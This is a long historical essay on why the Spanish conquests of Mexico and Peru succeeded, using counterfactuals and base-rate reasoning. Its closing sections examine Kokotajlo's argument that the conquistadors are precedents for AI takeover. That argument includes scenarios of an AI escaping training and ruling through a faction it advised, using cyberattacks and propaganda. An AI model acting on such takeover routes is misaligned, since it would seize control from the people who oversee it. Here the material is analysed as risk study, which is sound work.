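The military historian John Guilmartin analysed the fighting from 1532 to 1539 in "The Cutting Edge", his chapter in Andrien and Adorno's *Transatlantic encounters* (1991). He considered steel weapons, armour and horses more important than firearms, and also stressed how well small groups of Spaniards fought together. PBS ranks the weapons similarly. Pizarro had only about a dozen harquebuses, though their noise frightened people. Steel swords and lances cut through the Incas' quilted armour, while Inca clubs could batter a man in a steel helmet but rarely killed him.

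Inca soldiers could still do harm from a distance, and the sling was their deadliest missile weapon, according to EBSCO. Juan Pizarro, who couldn't wear a helmet because of an earlier jaw wound, died during the siege of Cusco after a stone hit him on the head. His death is only one case, but it supports Guilmartin's emphasis on armour.

The ambush at Cajamarca is a poor test of any of this, because the Spaniards attacked a packed crowd in an enclosed square and owed much of their success to surprise and panic. Most of the people they killed could barely fight back. The siege of Cusco is a better test, because Manco's men had lived alongside the Spaniards for more than two years and knew what horses and swords could do. They set fire to the city's thatched roofs and penned the Spaniards into a small area. Even so, about 190 Spaniards and their local allies held out, and their horsemen could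 usually break up Inca troops on level ground.

The Spaniards often did worse on steep ground. In November 1533 Atahualpa's soldiers caught Soto's advance party on a slope at Vilcaconga, near Cusco, and killed several Spaniards before reinforcements saved the rest. In 1536 Pizarro sent several columns from the coast and the highlands to help Cusco. Inca forces trapped them in narrow valleys, rolled boulders down on them and killed most of the men. These Spaniards had the same weapons and horses as those who survived in Cusco, so the advantage that weapons and horses gave depended heavily on terrain.

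Inca commanders adapted to the Spanish cavalry by fighting where horses could not move freely or by altering the ground. At Ollantaytambo, down the valley from Cusco, Manco's men diverted a river to flood the plain under the cavalry, which had to retreat. The military historian Ian Heath, quoted in How to Peru's *Inca Warfare*, describes the Inca changes as "largely of a defensive nature". *Ploughing up the battlefield; Inca warfare, conquest and resilience* (Meddens and Lane, 2022) argues that Andean people changed their methods of fighting quickly but took longer to change the principles behind them.

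Like the Mexica's pits and broken causeways, these defences could not drive the Spaniards out of a place they already held. Manco also had to feed his army, and many of his soldiers went home to plant crops during the siege. The farming calendar had limited Aztec campaigns too. So cavalry and steel look like a repeatable advantage, as long as the Spaniards could reach open ground or a defensible town. Pizarro first had to cross the mountains, which Atahualpa allowed him to do.

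### Allies who came after the ambush

Cortés had thousands of allies, about 6,000 according to Macmillan, when he first entered Tenochtitlan. Pizarro had interpreters and porters at Cajamarca but no allied army. Patel (2026) introduces *Si Sheppard*, an interview with the military historian, by stating that Indigenous people made up 99% of the conquistadors' forces in both conquests. That figure fits the siege of Tenochtitlan but not the ambush at Cajamarca, where 168 Spaniards did nearly all the fighting.

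Allies became important once Atahualpa was a prisoner. The Huanca, who lived in the Jauja valley on the road to Cusco, had supported Huascar and were under occupation by one of Atahualpa's armies. They gave the Spaniards food, porters and soldiers. They recorded what they gave on *khipus*, the knotted cords that the Incas used for accounts, and later presented these records to a Spanish court to support claims for reward. Like the Tlaxcalans when they petitioned the king, the Huanca had a reason to claim as much as they could, but an itemised account is harder to inflate than a story about loyalty.

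Two northern peoples had similar motives. Atahualpa had massacred many of the Cañari of what is now southern Ecuador for siding with his brother. The Chachapoya of northern Peru had rebelled against Inca rule before. Men from both groups and some of Manco's own relatives fought beside the Spaniards in Cusco in 1536. Without this help, the Spaniards would probably have lost the city, because they had too few men to guard the walls, find food and attack the fortress above it.

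Steve Stern studied what happened to such bargains in Huamanga, a highland region between Lima and Cusco. The chapter on the early years in his *Peru’s Indian Peoples and the Challenge of Spanish Conquest* is called "Rise and Demise of the Post-Incaic Alliances". In *El Taki Ongqoy y la sociedad andina*, he explains that Spaniards and local people cooperated in many ways, but their conflicting interests made these alliances precarious from the start. Southern Affairs' summary of the book, also titled *Peru’s Indian Peoples and the Challenge of Spanish Conquest* (1982), notes that colonists also exploited Indigenous rivalries effectively.

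The Spaniards founded the town of Huamanga only in 1539, so Stern's evidence mostly concerns how they held the highlands. It helps explain why Atahualpa's fall did not simply put another Inca in charge, but not why he fell. Many communities wanted to end Inca rule but did not want Spanish rule, and for some years they could treat the Spaniards as useful partners. A section of Sheppard's interview is headed "Diplomacy was just as important as technology", which seems right for the march to Cusco and the siege, but much less so for the ambush.

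Resentful subjects gave the Spaniards a structural advantage, as they had in Mexico. If Lakeman's figures are roughly right, about 1% of the empire's people were ethnic Incas. The Incas had conquered much of the empire within the previous century, and several of its peoples had tried to break away. But the Spaniards could use this resentment only after they had shown that an Inca ruler was vulnerable. Their main alliances in Peru came after they seized the ruler, so the sequence differed from that in Mexico, where the alliance with Tlaxcala came first.

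### One man in the square

Capturing Atahualpa worked partly because the Inca state was well organised. Macmillan describes four regions and eighty provinces, with officials at every level and a road network that carried orders from the top. Once Pizarro held the emperor, those orders served the Spaniards. Atahualpa told his army not to attack and his officials to send treasure, and for months they largely obeyed. One of his best generals, Chalcuchimac, even came to Cajamarca and became a prisoner too.

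Macmillan argues more generally that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires were easier to take over than the Maya of Yucatán, who had no single ruler to capture and kept some independence until the end of the seventeenth century. This is plausible for Peru but less so for the Aztecs, who ruled indirectly and replaced Moctezuma within months. But the Incas had just fought a civil war over who should rule, and Huascar's supporters saw Atahualpa as a usurper. His capture stopped his own army and pleased Huascar's supporters. Capturing an emperor whom everyone accepted would have given Pizarro control of more people but fewer willing helpers.

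Capturing Atahualpa got the Spaniards into the heart of the country but did not give them lasting control of it. It gave them time to receive Almagro's reinforcements, who nearly doubled their numbers before they had to fight. The effect wore off after Atahualpa's death, when his generals resisted on the road to Cusco and around Quito. By 1536 the Spaniards had no comparable hostage, and Manco could raise a far larger army than the one at Cajamarca.

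Accounts differ on why Atahualpa came to the square. Macmillan writes that he planned to lure the Spaniards into a trap, take their horses and ablest men, and kill the rest. We know of this plan from Spanish accounts, which may be no more reliable than Cortés's story of a plot at Cholula. In World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas*, the historian Kim MacQuarrie says Atahualpa was probably curious, and calls this a fatal strategic mistake. The art historian Adam Herring told SMU, his university, that "the Inca were overconfident."

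These explanations are compatible. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and his army outnumbered the Spaniards by more than 200 to one. Whether he wanted to study them or kill them, he had no obvious reason to fear them in a town he controlled. He also had no reason to expect them to attack him personally, in the middle of his empire, at their first meeting.

This is a good place for a counterfactual by Hassig's standards, because Atahualpa could have sent a general, kept Pizarro waiting or brought armed troops into the town without anyone else having acted differently up to that moment. Without the hostage, the Spaniards would have been surrounded by an army. They might have fought their way out over open ground, but they would still have had to cross the mountains to reach the coast. The columns that died in the gorges in 1536 suggest how that retreat would have gone. An attack during the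 climb to Cajamarca, a month or less before the ambush, could also have ended the expedition.

Atahualpa's decision to come lightly armed was therefore at least partly luck for the Spaniards. Pizarro had invited him and prepared the ambush, which took skill and nerve, but he could not make Atahualpa accept. It is less surprising that Atahualpa let the Spaniards get near him at all. Moctezuma had also let a few hundred Spaniards come to him when he could have fought them on the road. Neither ruler knew about the other, which makes their similar choices seem less like a fluke. A ruler with tens of thousands of soldiers could reasonably treat a few hundred strangers as a curiosity or a prize, and only somebody who knew how Spaniards behaved would have seen the danger.

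### Arriving as the war ended

Macmillan dates Pizarro's landing to 13 May 1532, "the very day" that Atahualpa won the empire. The two events probably didn't fall on the same day, since many accounts put Huascar's final defeat later that year. The claim also makes the Spaniards' opportunity look shorter than it was. The civil war lasted several years and left hatreds that continued after both brothers were dead. Pizarro could have arrived somewhat earlier and offered his help to either side, or somewhat later and found Huascar's followers still looking for revenge.

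If Pizarro had come in force in 1528, he might have met an empire that was still united, or had only just lost its ruler. He had neither the men nor the royal licence then, so he did not plan the delay that helped him. The timing of the ambush was even more accidental. Atahualpa happened to be in northern Peru, on his way south to Cusco, when the Spaniards came up from the coast. A few months later, they might have had to march most of the length of the country to find him.

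The Spaniards would likely have found some division among the Incas whenever they came. Asked in an earlier interview with Patel whether both empires were at a weak point, the writer Charles C. Mann said that there is "always fighting at the top". The Incas had no fixed rule that the eldest son inherited, and Huayna Capac had faced rivals when he was young. But a plot at court is much less useful to an invader than a war that sets whole provinces against one another, and the Spaniards were lucky to find a division on that scale.

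### What Pizarro knew

Cortés's account had been in print for a decade when Pizarro marched inland. Pizarro probably couldn't read, but the story was well known in the Spanish colonies. According to Cartwright, Cortés returned to Spain in May 1528, when the king honoured him. Pizarro arrived soon afterwards to ask for his licence. Many histories say the two met, though we don't know what Cortés told him.

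Spaniards had also captured chiefs in the Caribbean and Panama for years, and Pizarro was a veteran of Panama. The conquest of Mexico showed that the method could work on an emperor and that the rewards could be enormous. That made it easier to raise money and men for Peru and to persuade the king to approve the expedition. So the conquest of Mexico made the conquest of Peru more likely to be attempted and more likely to succeed.

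The Incas had no such example. Macmillan notes that they knew nothing of the Aztec empire or its collapse, and Sheppard's interview includes a part headed "The Aztecs and Incas did not learn from each other". Atahualpa's scouts could count Pizarro's men and describe their horses, but they could not tell him what had happened to Moctezuma. A warning that Spaniards took rulers hostage might have kept him out of the square. Manco, who had been the Spaniards' prisoner, directed his war in 1536 from beyond their reach.

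This difference in knowledge gave the Spaniards a structural advantage and means that Peru was not an independent second trial. The table below shows where the two cases differ.

| | Mexico | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards who entered the ruler's territory | About 300 | 168 |
| Local allies when they seized him | Thousands | Few |
| Smallpox during the campaign | Well documented | No clear evidence |
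| Main political division | Rival and subject city-states | Civil war and conquered peoples |
| Earlier conquest to copy | None on this scale | Mexico |

Peru counts against any explanation that depends on something found only in Mexico. Pizarro won without Cortés, Tlaxcala or a fleet on a lake, and probably without an epidemic during his campaign. Steel, horses, divided opponents and Spanish experience of seizing rulers helped in both conquests, so we can't tell which mattered most by comparing the two.

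Pizarro's success in Peru may be weaker evidence that the Spanish had lasting advantages if knowing about Mexico helped him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start undecided between two views. The first is that lasting advantages gave an expedition like Cortés's or Pizarro's a 60% chance of success. The second is that it needed great luck and had only a 10% chance. The fall of Mexico would raise our confidence in the first view from 50% to about 86%, and an independent success in Peru would raise it to about 97%. But suppose that knowing about Mexico improved Pizarro's chances to 70% on the first view and 30% on the second. Peru would then raise our confidence to only about 93%, leaving more than twice as much doubt as an independent success would.

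The two conquests are more independent on the Aztec and Inca side than on the Spanish side, because Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done but Atahualpa could not learn from what Moctezuma had done. Peru is therefore better evidence about how large empires reacted to a few armed strangers than about what Spaniards could do without a precedent. Both calculations also leave out every expedition that failed, and including those could lower our confidence much more than Pizarro's use of Cortés's example does.

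## If Cortés had failed, would another expedition have succeeded?

Cortés could easily have lost in 1521, but Spain could still have conquered Mexico later. To judge a later expedition's chances, we need to consider how the defeat would have changed both sides and how often Spanish expeditions failed elsewhere.

A second-order counterfactual is a claim that even if an event had gone differently, history would later have returned to much the same outcome by another route. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, prefers the term "redirecting counterfactual" and gives an example from the Vietnam War. Many people think a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 led the United States to escalate the war. McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along.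 If he was right, preventing the attack would have done little more than delay the escalation.

Another trigger for the same event may come by chance or because somebody wants one. Lebow (2009) argues in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914 and no war had followed, Europe would have had at least an even chance of staying peaceful for the next decade. One of his reasons is that Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany onto the defensive by 1917. Levy replies that German leaders could see this coming and would have wanted to fight before it happened.

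The Spaniards in the Caribbean were also looking for an opportunity. Three expeditions had left Cuba for Mexico in three years before Narváez went after Cortés. Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, was sending ships to the coast north of Vera Cruz, and in 1523 he came himself with several hundred men. Similarly, in 1534 Pedro de Alvarado sailed from Guatemala to Ecuador to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Dyck describes how he made a disastrous crossing of the snow-covered Andes and found that Pizarro's partner Almagro had already founded a Spanish town at Quito. If Almagro had failed, Alvarado's army would still have been on its way.

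Lebow objects to calling an outcome likely when the steps that led to it could easily have failed. He and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all believed that it had to end when and how it did, yet they also insisted that the crucial steps could have failed without their skill. Lebow thinks these beliefs conflict, because an inevitable outcome should not depend on such uncertain steps. This is a good objection to the claim that Tenochtitlan had to fall in 1521, but a weaker one to the claim that the city would have fallen eventually, as long as there were other ways for that to happen.

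Suppose, with invented numbers, that every expedition had a 30% chance of taking Tenochtitlan. The chance of at least one success in four attempts would be about 76%. Now suppose that each failure taught the Aztecs something and frightened off some investors, so that the chance fell from 30% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. The chance of at least one success would then be about 52%. The chance of a later conquest therefore depends on what the Aztecs and the Spanish would have learned from the first defeat.

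### Hassig's Mexico after the death of Cortés

In *The Immolation of Hernán Cortés*, an essay from *What If?* (1999) reposted by Weapons and Warfare, Hassig supposes that nobody rescued Cortés on the causeway on 30 June 1521. Cortés's death alone would not be enough to stop the conquest because, as Hassig recognised in 2001, an intact army could return with reinforcements under another captain. In the essay, the Spaniards also lose their allies, quarrel and try to retreat 200 miles to the coast through hostile country, and most of them die on the way.

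News of Cortés's failure would have reached Spain in the late summer or autumn of 1522 at the earliest, and no response could have arrived before the following summer. The king was unlikely to send an army, since private captains carried out these conquests. Cortés had disobeyed the governor, Velázquez, and his failure would have made it easy for the king to support Velázquez, who had planned to trade with Mexico rather than settle it. Hassig imagines a single trading port on the Gulf coast, like Macao, where the Portuguese traded with China.

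Hassig doubts that the Spaniards would have been content with trade for long, especially after Velázquez died in 1524. But the islands would have needed time to replace about 2,000 lost men, and fewer people would have emigrated from Spain without the success in Mexico to attract them. He thinks the Spaniards would have conquered Peru first and returned to Mexico in the mid to late 1530s, by which time it would have been too late.

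The Aztecs would have used the time to replace disloyal rulers. Tlaxcala would probably have deposed its pro-Spanish leaders and joined the Aztecs to avoid being conquered. The Aztecs would also have had swords, armour and crossbows captured from the Spanish, and perhaps some guns and horses. They could not make or repair iron, but Cortés's allies had already learned to make excellent copper-headed crossbow bolts. The ingredients of gunpowder were available locally, although the Aztecs did not know how to combine them.

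Captured Spaniards could have taught the Mexica how the Spanish fought. Gonzalo Guerrero, shipwrecked off Yucatán in 1511, had become a military leader among the Maya and refused to rejoin his countrymen when Cortés asked him to. Hassig expects that some of Cortés's men would also have changed sides, if only to avoid being sacrificed.

Hassig argues mainly from the Tlaxcalans' reason for wanting the Spaniards as allies, which was that they could break an enemy line. If the Aztecs could do this too, using captured weapons, local rulers would have had less to gain from joining a new Spanish expedition, and the larger Aztec armies would have won. This follows well from his account of the original alliance, but it may overestimate the captured weapons. Only about 1,000 Spaniards took part in the siege, so the Aztecs would have had at most a few hundred good swords for tens of thousands of soldiers.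 After fifteen years without a smith, many would have broken or rusted. Smugglers at the trading port might have supplied more, as Hassig suggests, but then the result would depend on the port as well as on Cortés's death.

A bigger problem is Hassig's assumption that the Spaniards would have conquered Peru on much the same schedule. The conquest of Mexico made it easier for Pizarro to raise men and get a royal licence. In Hassig's scenario, the most famous recent attack on an American empire had ended with Cortés being sacrificed. Pizarro might still have gone, but it would have been harder to find backers. Elster found a similar flaw in Fogel's America without railways, where an assumption needed for the later steps is hard to reconcile with the change at the start. Without Peruvian silver and gold, a second expedition to Mexico might have come later or with fewer men.

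Hassig continues the story for centuries, until a constitutional monarchy in Mexico may have stopped the United States at the Mississippi. Each extra step makes such a story less reliable. Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to show that history is contingent, then describe the alternative as if it could have gone only one way. Hassig's account of the 1520s is a serious argument about people whose interests we know, but the later parts are mostly speculation.

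Hassig's essay seems to conflict with his 2016 article, but both could be right. In the article, he treats the exact year of the conquest as unimportant and Spanish expansion as probably inevitable, given the islands' growing population and the greed that had drawn people there. If Cortés had first landed in 1525, he would have met Aztecs who had never fought Spaniards, whereas an expedition after his defeat would have met people who had fought Spaniards for two years and won. So expansion could have been likely from the start and still have become much harder after one bad failure.

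### The expeditions that failed or took decades

Later Spanish expeditions did not reliably succeed, even when they were as large as Cortés's. The table gives the number of Spaniards at or near the start of each campaign, excluding Indigenous allies, porters and slaves.

| Campaign | Spaniards | Aim | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | About 450–600 | Exploration and trade, then conquest | 1519–1521 | Took Tenochtitlan |
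| Pizarro in Peru | 168 | Conquest | 1532–1533 | Took Cusco; an Inca state survived until 1572 |
| Narváez in Florida | About 600 | Conquest and government | 1527–1528 | Destroyed; four men reached Mexico City in 1536 |
| De Soto in Florida and beyond | About 600 | Conquest and settlement | 1539–1543 | Leader died; about half the men escaped to Mexico |
| The Montejos in Yucatán | About 400 | Conquest and settlement | 1527–1546 | Two failures, then control of the north |
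| Valdivia and his successors in southern Chile | About 200 | Conquest and settlement | 1550–1641 | Spain accepted a frontier with the Mapuche |

Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés in 1520, left Spain in June 1527 with five ships and royal authority to "conquer and govern" the coast from the River of Palms, in Mexico, to Florida. His treasurer, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, described the voyage in *La Relación* (Texas State University). More than 100 people stayed behind at Santo Domingo, and others died in a hurricane in Cuba. According to EBSCO, only about 400 were left when Narváez sailed for Florida in the spring of 1528. According to Texas A&M International University, 80 survivors were shipwrecked on or near Galveston Island, Texas, that November. Not Even Past attributes the disaster to shipwrecks, hunger and fighting with Indigenous peoples, particularly the Apalachee. Because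 the expedition had lost a third of its people before it reached Florida, it is as much evidence of the dangers of the sea as of Indigenous resistance.

De Soto is a better test because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and paid for his expedition with his share of Atahualpa's ransom. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 200 horses and tried the same method, seizing chiefs and making their people supply food and porters. But each chief controlled only his own territory, so de Soto needed a new hostage every few weeks. In October 1540 one of these hostages, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush at the fortified town of Mabila. The Spaniards burned the town and claimed to have killed more than 2,000 people, but they lost much of their equipment. De Soto had found no empire and very little gold when he died beside the Mississippi in 1542.

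Francisco de Montejo tried to conquer Yucatán in the late 1520s and again in the early 1530s, and failed both times. Many of his men deserted during the second attempt when they heard about the riches of Peru. His son returned in 1540, founded Mérida in 1542 and put down a large revolt in 1546. The Maya kingdom of the Itza, in the forests to the south, stayed independent until 1697.

The Mapuche of southern Chile did even better. Pedro de Valdivia, who had founded Santiago in 1541, moved into their territory in 1550, and in 1553 the Mapuche defeated and killed him. Their commander, Lautaro, had been his servant and knew how Spaniards used horses. After a second great uprising in 1598, the Spaniards lost all their towns on the mainland south of the Biobío River. In 1641 they accepted the river as a frontier with the Mapuche, who by then had their own cavalry.

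### Did empires fall faster because they had a centre?

A common explanation for this pattern, which Macmillan applies to Peru and Yucatán, is that an invader could take over a centralised empire from the top. Anyone who held the Inca ruler or his capital could use the state's storehouses and labour tribute to feed his own army. The Mapuche chose war leaders for particular campaigns and had nobody whose surrender would bind everyone else. For example, De Soto used hostages in both Peru and North America, with very different results.

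Chile offers another test because the Incas had ruled only its north and centre, roughly as far as the Maule River. The Spaniards held that region but lost most of their towns further south, where people had not lived under an empire. However, the Incas may have stopped near the Maule because the people beyond it were hard to conquer, in which case both empires failed there for the same reason.

The Aztecs fit this explanation less neatly, because they soon replaced Moctezuma. Cortés had to take the capital. Many of Tenochtitlan's tributary states changed sides before it fell or accepted Spanish authority soon after. The nearby Tarascan state, which had its own king and capital and had often beaten the Aztecs, submitted in 1522 with little fighting. That supports the idea that centralised states fell faster, but the Tarascans knew what had just happened to Tenochtitlan.

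Guatemala counts against the idea. The K'iche' and Kaqchikel Maya had kings and capitals, yet fighting there went on for most of the period from 1523 to 1541. The Kaqchikels first fought beside Alvarado against the K'iche', then rebelled against him, and rebelled again between 1533 and 1535 under their king Cahí Ymox. Dyck's review of recent work on this war suggests that the Spaniards' relations with their allies may have mattered as much as how the enemy governed itself. In Mexico, most of the Spaniards' allies left after the defeat of 30 June 1521 but came back to finish the siege, while in Guatemala their main allies turned against them.

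The places also differed in wealth and geography. The Spaniards stayed in Mexico and Peru because there was treasure and millions of farmers could support them. They had less reason to keep fighting in Florida, which was poor by comparison and far from help. Centralisation probably helps explain why the Spaniards could take control of the Inca and Aztec empires so quickly, but it explains less well why some expeditions starved or why their backers gave up.

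### What the failures do to the odds

Mexico and Peru are famous because the Spaniards won there, so judging the Spaniards' chances from these two cases introduces a selection effect. To estimate the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed, we also need to count the failures.

Suppose, using invented figures, that every expedition had a 10% chance of success if luck was the explanation and a 60% chance if structure was. Two successes in two attempts would then have a probability of 1% under the luck hypothesis (0.1 × 0.1) and 36% under the structure hypothesis (0.6 × 0.6), so they would favour structure by 36 to 1.

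Now suppose there were ten attempts and the other eight failed. A failure has a probability of 90% on the luck hypothesis and 40% on the structure hypothesis, so each one favours luck by 2.25 to 1, and eight favour it by about 657 to 1. The two successes favour structure by 36 to 1, which leaves odds of about 18 to 1 for luck. Two successes in ten is much closer to the one we would expect on the luck hypothesis than to the six we would expect on the structure hypothesis. Only five failures are needed to outweigh the two successes.

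Two famous conquests would not be very surprising even if they were mostly luck. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the probability of at least two successes would be about 26% in ten attempts and about 61% in twenty.

The number of attempts depends on how we count them. If we treat the four later campaigns in the table as failures, the record favours structure by about 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If we count Yucatán as three attempts, two of which failed, the record favours structure by nearly 4 to 1. But the table is incomplete. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, the judge who reported the smallpox outbreak of 1520, took about 600 people to the Atlantic coast of North America in 1526, and only about 150 came back. We could also add Alvarado's expedition to Ecuador and the Welsers, German bankers who governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556 without establishing a lasting colony. If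 we count these three as failures, the record favours luck by about 3 to 1.

A more serious problem is that these expeditions faced very different opponents, so we should not assume they all had the same chance of success. Suppose Spaniards had a 60% chance against an empire with a capital but only a 10% chance against scattered peoples. If both successes were against empires and all eight failures were against scattered peoples, the failures would be just as likely under this mixed hypothesis as under the luck hypothesis. They would cancel out, and the odds against luck would return to 36 to 1. Failures in Florida would then be weak evidence about whether Tenochtitlan was vulnerable.

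Separating the cases this way is reasonable, but a historian who already knows the results can always find some feature that the successes share. There are independent reasons to think centralisation mattered, such as de Soto's experience with hostages, but Guatemala shows that it wasn't a reliable guide to the outcome. With so few empires to compare, a ratio of 36 to 1 is much too high. The failures are better evidence against general Spanish superiority than against a Spanish advantage over empires.

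### A second attempt on Tenochtitlan

None of these cases closely matches an expedition to Mexico after Cortés's defeat, because no American empire destroyed a Spanish invasion and then faced another. So we have to consider separately which of the original advantages would have lasted.

Smallpox would have helped a later expedition less. If the Spaniards had returned in 1536, most people over sixteen who had lived through the epidemic of 1520 would have been immune. A new outbreak would have killed mainly children and adolescents, sparing most of the army. But other diseases could have taken its place. Measles came in 1531 in the real world, and traders could have brought it to Hassig's port. If the epidemic of 1545 was a native fever, it might have struck anyway, and an expedition that arrived soon after could have found the Aztecs weaker than in 1521.

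The Spaniards would probably have found allies again, but less easily. Hassig thinks the empire would have become only slightly more united. The Aztecs would have created exiles and resentful families by punishing disloyal cities, and Tlaxcala might not have accepted its new position for long. But every ruler would have known what happened to those who backed the Spaniards in 1521. The first large ally would have been much harder to win, and other allies had tended to wait for a large one to join first.

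Spanish steel, horses and ships would still have helped a later expedition, since the Aztecs could have copied only some of them. The Aztecs would have benefited most from what they had learned, such as not to let armed Spaniards near their ruler and to attack a landing force before it found allies. During the war they had fixed captured swords to poles to use against horses, and in peacetime they could have trained whole units to fight this way. But Spanish ships usually arrived just as Aztec soldiers were going home to farm, and they would still have had to plant maize even if they expected an attack.

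Other peoples who had learned how Spaniards fought had mixed success. Manco Inca kept out of their reach in 1536 but could not retake Cusco. The Mapuche used their knowledge to drive the Spaniards out of most of southern Chile. An Aztec state that had been warned would have had one advantage over Manco, because the Spaniards would have been on a beach rather than already inside a major city with local allies.

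The closest comparison may be Yucatán, where the Spaniards failed twice and took nearly twenty years to conquer much of the country. But by 1540 they could draw supplies and men, including Nahua soldiers, from Mexico. If Cortés had lost, a new expedition would have had no such base and would have had to sail from the Caribbean islands or Spain. A conquest by the 1550s still seems more likely than not to me, because Spaniards knew how rich Mexico was and the Aztecs could not attack them in Cuba. It would probably have taken a larger army and more than one attempt, though Hassig could be right that the Aztecs would have held out.

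## How did the conquest become an argument about AI takeover?

Whether another expedition would have taken Mexico is mainly a question for historians. People who write about AI are more interested in how a few hundred newcomers could win at all. Many of them worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive control over human affairs against the will of the people they displace. The conquistadors look like a counterexample to the natural assumption that an AI would need overwhelming power to do this, because they won without it.

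Daniel Kokotajlo gave this argument its best-known form in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and also posted it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He warned that he was not a historian, and at that point he had read only Wikipedia articles on the subject.

### Three conquerors and four handicaps

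Kokotajlo's three cases were Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the years after 1506. Kokotajlo argued that all three men succeeded quickly despite four handicaps, and suggested how an AI might succeed despite them too.

| Handicap | Kokotajlo's historical evidence | His AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny share of the world's power | Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had | AI advisers help one human faction win and end up ruling it |
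| Only a modest lead in technology and "cunning" | Armoured men could still die, and gunpowder was scarce | Better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, with no new physical technology |
| Little knowledge of the opponent | Cortés had heard only rumours of a rich empire | An AI escapes from training knowing a few general facts about its makers |
| Disunity | Cortés had to defeat an army sent to arrest him | AI systems compete fiercely with one another and still take over |

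Kokotajlo concluded that a small AI taking over the world in "mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think. This is a modest claim, because even a very lucky success shows that something is possible. In the discussion that followed, he made the stronger claim that a small group can sometimes "reliably" take over a large region. Luck matters much more for this claim, because a group that needs a lot of luck to succeed can't do so reliably.

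Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors must have had better strategy and diplomacy as well as better technology. He imagined Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. Kokotajlo doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He thought the conquistadors' advantage in strategy and diplomacy came from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century.

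The result of this thought experiment depends on which 500 warriors Cortés chose. Tlaxcalans would have had thousands of comrades who already wanted to defeat the Aztecs and lacked only a reliable way to break an Aztec line. If Hassig is right about how the battles worked, Spanish weapons in Tlaxcalan hands might have been enough, at least until the powder ran out, so the experiment is weak evidence for Spanish cunning. Kokotajlo's point about experience is better, because Cortés's cleverest moves had precedents in the Caribbean, while the Aztecs had no earlier case to learn from.

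In a later comment, Kokotajlo offered Japan as a contrast. Japan's rulers had been following world events through Dutch and Chinese visitors to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had told them that the American naval officer Matthew Perry was coming before he arrived in the 1850s to force the country open. Kokotajlo guessed that the emperor had stayed well away from Perry, then checked and found that the emperor was a figurehead but that the man who actually governed had kept his distance. Japan modernised and stayed independent. Kokotajlo allowed that Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more. Perry also wanted a treaty rather than conquest, so Japan faced a lesser threat than the Aztecs did.

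Some of the evidence for the four handicaps is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo wrote that Cortés's men were cut off from resupply. That was roughly true when they marched inland in 1519, but later ships brought enough men to more than double the number of Spaniards before the siege of 1521. The three cases are also not independent, since Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, as Kokotajlo acknowledged.

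The Spaniards' quarrels puzzled him most. He asked why they could split the local people into factions when no ambitious local ruler did the same to them. One reader replied that the two sides had exploited each other, and that the Spaniards' allies had lost the power struggle after the victory. This is close to the view of historians such as Restall and Navarrete. Another reader suggested that language helped protect the Spaniards, because an outsider who wanted to turn one of them against Cortés would have had to speak through Cortés's interpreter.

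### "More power than the rest of the world combined"

After publishing the essay, Kokotajlo explained that he was answering people who claimed that an entity would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He had heard this from several people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Such an entity would have to start as something like a major state, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Growth that fast might happen if AI began to improve itself rapidly in one place, but they thought the improvement would probably be spread across many places. This is Kokotajlo's summary, so it may not represent Grace's or Christiano's views fairly. Grace had given him feedback on a draft of the essay.

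In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo called this kind of reasoning "The China Argument". China is far more capable than any individual person but cannot take over the world, so, according to the argument, an AI would have to be far more capable than China to do it. He thought the argument relied on a mistaken idea of how conquest works. He also believed the disagreement had practical consequences. As an example, he cited a report in which Joe Carlsmith gave a power-seeking AI a 40% chance of taking over the world once it had escaped human control and caused at least a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo thought this estimate was low.

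The siege of Tenochtitlan contradicts only part of the view that Kokotajlo was answering. On Navarrete's figures, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by about two to one, so the winning side was stronger, but the Spaniards had brought very little of that strength with them. The case suggests that a newcomer need not start out with most of the power if it can draw on other people's power. It is still possible that the winning coalition has to be the stronger one.

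Kokotajlo also wrote that he had "vague, conspiracy-theory-esque worries" that, contrary to his own explanation, the conquistadors "really did just all get lucky". Their luck might then be an anthropic selection effect, which arises because we can observe only histories that led to observers like us. He did not find this plausible, but added that the conquistadors do seem lucky when you read the stories.

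Ordinary explanations are enough to account for why the conquistadors seem lucky. Cortés had reasons to make his victory look unlikely, and later writers copied his account. There is also a selection effect, because far more people have heard of Cortés and Pizarro than of the captains who died in Florida. Kokotajlo argued that he had not cherry-picked his examples, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and the conquistadors had not made many failed attempts. He was right that they won both of their wars against large empires, but many other expeditions failed, which is a reason to be less confident in the pattern he described.

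### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, made the main objection in the comments on *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Citing books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he argued that Old World diseases had destroyed the American societies, and that technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. If he was right, the conquests are a reason to worry about AI systems creating pandemics, but they provide little evidence about whether a small advantage in weapons and cunning is enough to take over.

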